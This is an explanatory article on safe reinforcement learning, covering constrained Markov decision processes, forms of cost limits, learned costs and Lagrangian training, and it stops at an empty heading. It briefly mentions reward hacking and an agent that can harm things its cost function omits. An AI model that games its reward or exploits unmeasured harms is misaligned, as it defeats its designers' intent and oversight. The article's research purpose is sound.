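# Safe reinforcement learning: constraints, hierarchical methods, game-theoretic methods and why violations persist

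## What safe reinforcement learning is

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error to do a task well while keeping harm, or the risk of harm, within stated limits. The agent can be a robot, a car, a power grid controller or a language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning has produced superhuman Go players and controllers for very complicated robots, mostly with the help of simulators, in which an agent can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone. Safe reinforcement learning matters when the simulator is too crude to learn from, or when the trained agent will work among people and expensive machinery.

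### A car that learns to drive

In a simple example, a car's controller starts with no knowledge of driving. Ten times a second it reads its sensors, and the readings (speed, position in the lane, distance to whatever is ahead) make up the state, s. It then picks an action, a, which sets how much to steer and how much throttle or brake to apply. The car moves into a new state, and the controller receives a reward, r, a number that the designer has programmed to reflect the task, such as one point for every ten metres of progress towards the destination.

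The controller's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. If the policy involves chance, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network, to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole journey. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away, or ten seconds for this car, has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Because the same policy will meet different traffic on different days, training aims to maximise the expected return, J(π), which is an average over journeys.

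Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The learner does not know those chances in advance, so it has to explore by taking actions that look second-best to find out what they do. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 1%, a car that makes ten decisions a second will do something random about once every ten seconds, which is very dangerous on a motorway. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". More sophisticated exploration is not obviously better. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed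 out that a method that commits to one bad plan for a long time could do more damage than scattered random actions.

### Adding a limit

The simplest way to make the car careful is to subtract points for a collision, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, and reckless driving earns 2 more but raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point. With a penalty of 50 points, the extra risk subtracts only half a point on average, so reckless driving still raises the car's score. With a penalty of 5,000, it lowers the score. But a car that is still learning and crashes on one trip in twenty then loses an average of 250 points per trip, more than it earns by completing one, so it scores best by staying parked.

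Ray, Achiam and Amodei made this argument in general terms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A designer cannot tell before training which penalty will give the level of safety they want. Even a penalty that eventually produces a careful driver does not ensure careful driving during training.

Their proposal was to keep safety out of the reward and give it a signal of its own. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s, a) that measures how unsafe a state or action is. For the car, c could be 1 at every step spent within two metres of another vehicle and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

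maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ].

The subscript t counts steps from the start of the journey. Σ_t sums over those steps, γ^t applies the discount, and E_π averages over the journeys that policy π produces. J_c(π) is the expected total discounted cost, which has the same form as the expected return with c in place of r. The cost limit d is the largest value of J_c(π) the designer will accept. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call the policies that meet every limit the feasible policy set. The definition assumes that at least one such policy exists.

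Suppose an aggressive policy has an expected return of 100 and an expected cost of 30, a brisk one has 85 and 20, and a timid one has 40 and 2. A limit of d = 25 rules out the aggressive policy, and the definition selects the brisk one because it has the higher return of the remaining two. The timid policy's expected cost is a tenth of the brisk one's, but the definition doesn't reward reducing cost below the limit. An expected cost of 20 can also mean a cost of 20 on every journey, or 200 on one journey in ten and nothing on the rest. Researchers have written stricter requirements, such as a cap on the probability of ever leaving a safe set of states, but the expected-cost form is standard. *SGPC (2026)*, a recent training method, starts from essentially the same definition.

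Some people doubt that constraints address the hard part of AI safety. They argue that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constrained learning only moves the problem of specifying what people want from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues answered that techniques for learning rewards from human data also work for costs. They also conjectured that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't resolve the original concern, because a CMDP limits only what its cost function measures, and its guarantee doesn't cover any harm that the function misses.

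### A safe result and a safe education

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two quite different aims, safety during learning and safety during deployment, which people often conflate.

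Training produces a sequence of policies, π_0, π_1, …, π_K. A safe product requires only that the final policy satisfy J_c(π_K) ≤ d, so earlier policies may violate the constraint by any amount. For safe exploration, the constraint must hold for every policy that drives the car, including the untrained π_0. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) treats this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

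Many papers reasonably aim only for a policy that is safe after training. *SB-TRPO (2025)*, a method for tasks with zero tolerance of unsafe states, leaves safe exploration out of scope on the assumption that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. By that standard, a car that crashes five thousand times in a simulator and never afterwards is a success, although the same training run on a real road would kill many people.

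A policy can also be unsafe even though no violations occurred in training. If a human instructor grabs the wheel before every collision, the car will finish training without a crash, but it may have learned nothing about when to brake. So a good training record doesn't establish that the final policy is safe, and a safe final policy is weak evidence that training was safe. Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the cost of the final policy separately from the average cost over the whole of training.

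Safe exploration is the much harder aim, and in its strict form it is nearly impossible for an agent that starts with no knowledge. As Yang and colleagues observe, an agent with no model of its surroundings can learn which actions are dangerous only by trying them, so it needs some prior knowledge from outside, though not necessarily much. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a person who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to choose the book.

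The distinction matters in practice because learning can continue after a product is released. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited (2024)* points out that self-driving companies advertise that they fine-tune their software on data from vehicles already on the road. In both accidents the paper discusses, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the probable cause more to inadequate safety measures around the system than to the technical failures themselves.

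### Safe now, and able to stay safe

A second confusion is to call a moment safe because the constraint is satisfied, even when a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall, with no room to steer around it, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Ignoring reaction time, the distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, which gives 400/10 = 40 metres. If the car is 30 metres from the wall, it still satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall". But even if it brakes fully from this point, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. To avoid the crash, it had to start braking at least 40 metres from the wall.

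The states from which a policy can go on satisfying the constraint for ever make up the feasible region. For the car and the wall there is an exact formula. Let x be the distance to the wall and define

F(x, v) = v²/2a − x.

A state is in the feasible region when F is zero or less. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, F is +10 because the car needs 40 metres to stop. At 17 m/s it would need only 28.9 metres, so it could stop in time from the same spot. Better brakes also help. With a deceleration of 10 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s falls to 20 metres. Feasibility therefore depends on what the machine can physically do as well as on where it is.

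It also depends on the driver's policy. The formula assumes a driver who brakes as hard as possible, so it describes the largest feasible region, the set of states from which at least one policy can stay safe. Each policy has its own feasible region, which is the same size or smaller. A policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it will crash if it has only 60 metres, even though a policy that brakes harder could stop in time. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) define feasibility relative to a policy in this way in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*.

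Researchers use the braking problem as a standard small test, partly because they can check a learned region against the formula. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it up with a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s² and a reward that penalises braking, which encourages the controller to brake as late as it can. They first tried controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and require only that those steps be free of collisions. With short plans, some cars crashed even when they started well inside the feasible region, because by the time the plan extended to the wall, the car could no longer stop. Longer plans removed the problem. They also trained a policy under a constraint that accounts for stopping distance. It still left the region and crashed after 50 training steps, but stayed inside after 10,000.

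If a CMDP's cost function registers only collisions, the doomed car incurs no cost during its last two seconds, and none for the earlier decision not to brake. The cost arrives with the collision, and a learner can in principle trace it back to that decision. But Hao and colleagues write that expected cost "does not directly describe" whether an action is pushing the system towards a state with no way out. The signal also gets sparser as violations get rarer, because a fairly safe agent has few crashes to learn from.

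### Where the field came from

The mathematics came from operations research and had little to do with learning. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed limits. One of its examples is controlling a queue with a single server. When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves such a problem exactly, though the best policy sometimes has to choose between actions at random. A learning agent does not know the probabilities, and it may face too many states to list in a table, as with the readings from a car's sensors.

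By 2015 the literature on risk in reinforcement learning was scattered, and García and Fernández sorted it into two families of methods. The first changes what the agent optimises. They illustrate it with an example from the 1990s in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another gets 310 every time (leaving out a small later reward common to both). An agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, risking a much worse outcome for an average gain of one point. The second family keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using a teacher, demonstrations or a measure of risk. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter-control task of a 2009 competition began with copies of error-free teacher policies, so it did not have to learn about crashes by crashing.

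A year later, Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems in AI safety, along with side effects, reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designer never intended), oversight that is impractical to apply often, and unfamiliar conditions after training. Their running example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Unlike reward hacking, this problem arises even when the objective is correct, because the harm comes from what the agent doesn't know yet. They acknowledged that engineers can often prevent such harm with a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when there are only a few ways to fail and the designers know them all beforehand, conditions that a power grid is unlikely to meet. The field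 has since moved partly beyond simulation, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports deployment on humanoid and flying robots.

### What a designer has to decide

The car's designers make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. They first choose what to limit, such as collisions, near misses or the chance of ever leaving the feasible region, and whether the limit applies on average or at every step. They then choose how to train the car under that limit, commonly with a penalty for unsafe behaviour whose adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and how much harm to tolerate while the car is learning. If they don't trust the policy on its own, they can add a filter that checks each action and overrides dangerous ones. They can use a single agent or split it into levels, with one choosing the route and another controlling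 the pedals, but then they must decide which level is responsible for safety. They can model other drivers as part of the environment or as players with their own aims, and a cautious designer might even model the weather as an opponent. Finally, they decide how to test the car and how many incident-free kilometres would show that it keeps to the limit.

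## Writing a safety requirement as a constraint

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Ray and colleagues identified two weaknesses of a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. A designer can't tell in advance how much safety it will produce, and it sets no standard for the policies that drive the car during training. A designer can apply a cost limit to all of those policies, though stating the limit doesn't enforce it. A limit is also closer to how people express safety requirements. An engineer or regulator might write "at most one near miss in a hundred journeys", but wouldn't write a penalty of 340 points per near miss.

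In some problems, no fixed penalty selects the policy that a constraint would. In the earlier driving example, the aggressive policy has a return of 100 and a cost of 30, and the timid one has a return of 40 and a cost of 2. Suppthe brisk policy's return were 65 instead of 85, still with a cost of 20. If these three policies are the only choices, a cost limit of 25 still selects the brisk one. Replacing the limit with a penalty of λ points per unit of cost never does, because the brisk policy beats the aggressive one only if λ is above 3.5 and beats the timid one only if λ is below about 1.4. As λ rises, the best policy switches directly from aggressive to timid at about 2.1.

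Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same result for a smooth problem, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit. Every penalty weight leads to an end of the interval, but the solution to the constrained problem lies between the ends.

Choosing between policies at random partly gets around this. An agent that drives aggressively on 82% of journeys and timidly on the rest has an expected cost of 25 and an average return of 89, which is higher than the brisk policy's. With a penalty of about 2.1, this mixture is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two policies, so the penalty alone can't fix the proportions. A designer who wanted to limit risk might also object to a car that drives recklessly on about four journeys out of five.

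Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to find the penalty weight that would make a neural network set half of its parameters to zero, whereas a constrained method needs one. Their argument about accountability seems to me the most important of the three for safety. Raising a published cost limit from 25 to 40 visibly relaxes a requirement, but lowering a penalty weight has the same effect and looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties are fine for soft preferences, and that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

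### Limits on averages, chances and tails

Write C for the total cost of one episode, which varies with the traffic and with any randomness in the policy. The standard constraint, leaving out discounting, is

E[C] ≤ d.

A constraint on expected cost suits harm that accumulates and averages out, such as tyre wear, where light wear one day offsets heavy wear on another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the tools for estimating one work for the other.

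For a single catastrophic failure, such as a spacecraft crashing on landing, a designer usually cares about the probability that it ever happens. A chance constraint limits that directly:

P(s_t is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ.

This is hard to optimise, because the probability doesn't break up into a sum over steps. A common workaround is to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. The probability of ever being unsafe is at most that number, so this guarantees the chance constraint, but it can be far too cautious. If a car that leaves its lane typically stays out for 50 steps, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number allows one departure in 5,000 journeys, when the designer would have accepted one in 100.

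Discounting causes the opposite error. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the journey, and the designer limits expected discounted cost to 0.01, hoping to allow at most a 1% chance of a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain crash at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the expected cost. A car making ten decisions a second could therefore crash 50 seconds into every journey and still meet the limit.

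Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad the worst episodes are:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d.

The minimising ν is the threshold that separates the worst 1 − α fraction of episodes from the rest, and the whole expression is the average cost within that fraction. With α = 0.95, it is the average over the worst 5% of episodes. (Some authors use α for the size of the tail, so their α = 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.95 here.) Investors use CVaR to limit large losses, and Kushwaha and colleagues list medical side effects and power grid failures among its other applications.

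### Limits on every step and every episode

Some requirements leave no room for averaging. A state-wise constraint applies at each step:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w for every t.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Limits on motor torque, grid voltage and a single dose of radiation have the same form. An agent must plan ahead to meet such a limit, because a car that has not hit a wall may already be too close to stop.

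An almost-sure constraint applies to the total cost of an episode, and requires that it stay within the limit with probability one:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

An almost-sure limit suits a hard budget, such as battery charge or a patient's cumulative dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares it with an expected-cost limit on a tiny problem. At each step, an agent goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or right, after which it gets no more of either. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under an expected limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies have an average return of 5, but the random one does more than 5 damage in about a third of episodes, and 20 or more in about one in 38.

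To go left exactly five times, the agent has to keep count, and an ordinary policy sees only the current state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this by adding the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step by the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t)) / γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. With no discounting, this is plain subtraction. Once z falls below zero, the agent pays a large fixed penalty, n, at every step in place of its normal task cost. The constraint has disappeared into the state and the objective, so any standard learning algorithm can be used.

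With an infinite n, a policy that achieves a finite total must stay within budget with probability one. Real training needs a finite n, so the method again has a penalty weight. This one mostly just has to be large enough, though it can also be too large. In a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

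Sootla and colleagues evaluated each policy on 100 episodes. On a single pendulum, their versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the limit in every episode, while methods that constrain average cost exceeded it in some. On the double pendulum, the average-cost methods learned policies that were cautious from some starting positions but risky from others. In a harder navigation task, Sootla and colleagues' method also had a few violations. Even no violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, so "probability one" describes the idealised problem better than the trained agent.

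Temporal logic covers rules about the order of events. "Do not enter the junction until you have stopped" becomes

(not enter) W stop,

where W, or "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does. Software converts the formula into a small automaton, here with three states: not yet stopped, stopped, and rule broken. As in Sauté RL, adding the automaton's state to the agent's own gives the policy the memory it needs. The designer can then charge a cost of 1 for reaching "rule broken". The formula settles what counts as a violation, and one of the other forms still has to settle how often violations may happen.

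### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the others. Both have an expected cost of 25.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| E[C] ≤ 25 | Meets it (25) | Meets it (25) |
| P(C > 25) ≤ 0.001 | Meets it (0) | Breaks it (0.01) |
| P(C > 0) ≤ 0.01 | Breaks it (1) | Meets it (0.01) |
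| CVaR_0.95(C) ≤ 25 | Meets it (25) | Breaks it (500) |
| P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Meets it | Breaks it |

At α = 0.95, policy B's CVaR is the mean cost of its worst 5% of episodes. A fifth of these have a cost of 2,500 and the rest have zero cost, so the CVaR is 500. At α = 0.99, only the worst 1% of episodes count, and the CVaR rises to 2,500.

The two chance constraints differ in which policy they accept. If cost counts scratches in the paint, A is better, because 25 scratches per journey may be tolerable and 2,500 mean a wrecked car. But if any cost above zero means that someone has been injured, B is better, because it injures someone on one journey in 100 and A does so on every journey. The designer therefore has to know what the cost stands for before choosing the form of the constraint.

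Whether a state-wise limit distinguishes the two policies depends on the cost at each step, which episode totals don't show. If A spreads its cost of 25 evenly over 2,500 steps and B incurs its cost of 2,500 in a single step, a limit of 1 per step accepts A and rejects B. If every unsafe step has a cost of exactly 1 under both policies, the same limit accepts both, and a limit of zero rejects both. Temporal-logic rules depend on the order of events, which the totals don't show either.

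Wachi and colleagues point out that the strictest form usually lowers the return, and they recommend choosing a form according to the level of safety the problem needs.

### Learning a cost that nobody can write down

This assumes that someone can write the function c. Often they can't, although they recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. The most direct remedy is to have people label individual states and actions as safe or unsafe and train a classifier on the labels. That takes a lot of labour, and people often find it easier to judge that a whole journey was dangerous than to identify the step that made it so.

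*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns a cost function from one safe-or-unsafe label per trajectory (a record of states and actions). Neither the cost function nor the limit is known in advance. The model estimates the probability that a trajectory is still safe after each step as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one per step. The learned cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If a lane change cuts the estimated probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor is 1/3 and its cost is about 1.1. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a factor of 1 and a cost of 0. The agent then trains under an ordinary expected-cost constraint, with a limit chosen so that about 90% of trajectories should be safe.

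They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with a true limit of 25, which the learner was not given. Average cost was below 25 on all of them. A simpler model that estimated a cost function and a limit separately did much worse, with an average cost of 284 on one task. Adding the same amount to the limit and to a trajectory's total cost leaves the prediction unchanged, so labels alone don't determine either number.

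Low and Kumar describe the returns as close to those of an agent that knew the true costs. This is fair for some tasks, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the return was 21% lower. The labels came from a script that applied the true limit without error, whereas people would make mistakes. Each task with published counts in the main results needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories, a workload people would probably object to.

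People find it easier to compare two things than to judge one in absolute terms. A person picks the better of two clips, and a model learns rewards that predict these choices. Developers of language models also use this technique to learn costs for text. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) added a reason to each choice. The agent drove a car in a racing game. A user first played for about five minutes inside a learned simulator, deliberately driving unsafely at times, and then compared 500 pairs of clips from those sessions. A safe clip got a preference label of 1 when paired with an unsafe one, and the preferred clip got 0.75 when both were safe.

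The model predicts the probability of preferring one clip over another from the difference in their total rewards. A label of 0.75 fits best when that difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, while the fit to a label of 1 keeps improving as the difference grows. The safety judgements therefore influence the learned reward more strongly than judgements about speed.

With justifications, the car drove on the grass significantly less than with plain preferences. It slowed down for bends, and its return fell. Giving justifications raised the total labelling time only from 59 minutes to about 66. The method tolerated errors about which of two safe clips was better, even when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of those answers, but performance collapsed once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

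This is a good way to collect safety judgements, but the method makes safety part of a single learned reward rather than a constraint with a limit that anyone could check. The objections to a fixed penalty therefore apply to it too.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Constraints may not help with alignment, the problem of making an agent do what its users intend, because the designer can get the reward function, the cost function, the limit or the form of the constraint wrong.

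The benchmark that Ray and colleagues built contains an example of an incomplete cost function. Its easier goal-reaching tasks include a fragile vase that is deliberately left out of the cost function, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. Learning the cost from people doesn't solve this problem, because the model learns only about the harms that the labellers saw and recognised.

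Ray and colleagues conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. They also argue that separating what to do from what not to do is useful prior knowledge, which should make safety requirements easier to learn. The transfer conjecture depends mainly on how much the definition of harm changes from task to task. A ban on striking people applies almost everywhere, but "do not cut a human" is the wrong rule for a surgical robot.

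Later work has tested parts of the conjecture, mostly by inferring constraints from demonstrations. This is difficult because, as *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) points out, many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who avoids a street may be obeying a rule or just prefer another route.

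Transferring learned constraints works in simple settings. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, a point-shaped robot with a different task and a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance with the transferred constraint, but not with constraints from two comparison methods. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), an agent that started with constraints from an earlier grid world learned faster in a new one and earned more reward than an agent that started from scratch.

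Neither experiment compares transferring a constraint with transferring a reward, which is what the conjecture is about. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) comes closer. It proves that its method for inferring constraints guarantees safety, and that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, cannot guarantee it. In its experiments, methods based on inferred rewards often performed poorly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a learned constraint keeps an agent safe on tasks it has never seen, but the analysis ignores errors caused by limited data.

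There is decent evidence that learned prohibitions can transfer, and some evidence that they transfer more safely than learned rewards. But the experiments are simulations in which the constraint means the same thing before and after transfer. Even then, transfer can be fragile. In the racing game, the car coped when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. The model had probably learned to recognise the road as grey and the grass as green, so although the rule about staying off the grass still applied, the model could no longer reliably identify the grass.

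## Solving the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers

Once a designer has chosen a reward, a cost function and a limit, an algorithm has to find the best policy that keeps the cost within the limit. The usual approach multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, as a fixed penalty does, but adjusts the weight during training. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

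This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which must be zero or more. It enters through a function called the Lagrangian, the expected return minus λ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Writing out J and J_c as sums over the same journey gives

L(π, λ) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λc(s_t, a_t) ) ] + λd.

For a fixed λ, the last term is a constant. Maximising L over policies is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r − λc in place of r, and any standard algorithm can work on it. To set λ, note that the slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_c(π). The algorithm moves λ down this slope:

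λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. If the limit is 25 and the policy's cost is 35, a step size of 0.05 raises λ by 0.5. The maximum with zero prevents a negative price, which would pay the agent for being unsafe.

### An example with one state

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. A fast action gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, a slow action gives a reward of 4 at a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. If the agent chooses the fast action with probability p, its expected return is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best policy therefore chooses the fast action 20% of the time, for an expected return of 5.2. Always choosing it would break the limit, and never choosing it would lower the expected return by 1.2. Constrained Markov decision processes often require a randomised policy like this one, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always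 has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ on cost, the fast action is worth 10 − λ and the slow one 4. The agent does best by always choosing the fast action when λ is below 6, and always choosing the slow one when λ is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of p is optimal, so the agent has no reason to choose p = 0.2 over any other value. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.1 would raise the best return by 0.6.

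This is why training oscillates. Suppose λ is 5.9, the step size is 1, and the agent finds the best policy for each new value of λ. At 5.9 the best policy is always fast, so its cost exceeds the limit by 0.8 and λ rises to 6.7. The best policy is then always slow, so λ falls by 0.2 per update, through 6.5, 6.3 and 6.1 back to 5.9, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle contains one fast policy and four slow ones. The agent is therefore fast 20% of the time on average, which is the correct rate, but no single policy in the cycle has that rate. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the designer gets either a policy with five times the permitted cost or one that never takes the fast action.

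### The training loop of PPO-Lagrangian

In practice nobody solves for the best policy at every price, because each solution would be a full training run. PPO-Lagrangian alternates small changes to the policy with small changes to λ. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy. In outline, the loop is:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording every state, action, reward and cost.
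2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_c.
3. Update λ with the formula above.
4. For each recorded action, estimate how much more reward (A) and how much more cost (A_c) it leads to than the policy's average from that state. Two "critic" networks, one predicting future reward and one predicting future cost, supply the averages.
5. Combine the two estimates into one score, (A − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
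6. Adjust the policy network to make high-scoring actions more likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round.
7. Retrain the critics on the new data and return to step 1.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains two of these choices. A single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed, and λ can change quickly, so the method uses separate critics for reward and cost. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy update steady. A multiplier of 99 weights cost 99 times as heavily as reward, and without the division the update could be large enough to destabilise learning.

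Proofs that this kind of loop converges usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may then go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### The policy and the multiplier as players in a game

The loop can also be read as a zero-sum game with payoff L. One player chooses the policy to maximize L, and the other chooses λ to minimize it.

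Suppose the policy player must commit first. If the policy exceeds the limit, the other player can raise λ without bound and drive the payoff to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest payoff the other player can force is J(π), reached by setting λ to zero. The policy player's best choice is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

If λ is chosen first, the policy player responds with the policy that maximizes L for that λ, and the payoff is the dual function, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ). In the one-state example, D(λ) is 10 − 0.8λ up to λ = 6 and 4 + 0.2λ above that. Its minimum, at λ = 6, is 5.2, the same as the best return under the constraint, so the order of play makes no difference. The pair p = 0.2, λ = 6 is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing alone.

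The lowest value of D can be higher than the best permitted return, and the difference is called the duality gap. In the earlier example with three driving policies, the best single policy within the limit had a return of 65, while the lowest value of D is about 89, so the gap is about 24. Letting the agent mix policies closes the gap, because the best permitted mixture also returns about 89.

The same happens in any constrained Markov decision process, though it isn't obvious, because return is a complicated, non-concave function of the policy. It becomes a simple function after a change of variable. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

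ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

When there are finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem becomes a linear programme:

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a)ρ(s, a)

subject to

Σ_{s,a} c(s, a)ρ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d,

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′, a′)ρ(s′, a′) for every s,

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The second constraint balances the flow by requiring the time spent in each state to equal the amount from starting there plus the amount from transitions into it. De Cooman and Suykens (2024) use this formulation in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* and note that linear programmes have no duality gap. Dividing the solution ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy π(a|s).

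Paternain, Chamon and colleagues extended the result to continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The proof takes two policies, each optimal for a different cost limit, and averages their occupancy measures. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so some single policy produces the average. That policy's return and cost are the averages of those of the original two policies. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which under Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap.

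The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some. If the network can match any policy to within ε (adding up the differences in action probabilities in the worst state), the best dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_r + λB_c) ε/(1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c bound the reward and cost per step and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds equal to 1, λ = 6, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 7, when the largest possible return is 100.

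Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks don't satisfy this assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that outputs a bell curve over throttle settings can't represent "slow 80% of the time and fast 20%", and the one-state example shows that a constraint sometimes requires such a policy.

One experiment tested the theory on a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Solving exactly for the best policy at each multiplier value effectively eliminated the duality gap, while taking a single gradient step per value shrank it more slowly. Forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share a decision made the policy coarser and widened the gap, and the coarsest policy failed to learn the task.

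A duality gap can also reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example but disappears if the probability is known exactly. The worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for cost, so a single occupancy measure no longer describes both.

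### A task that no fixed weighting can specify

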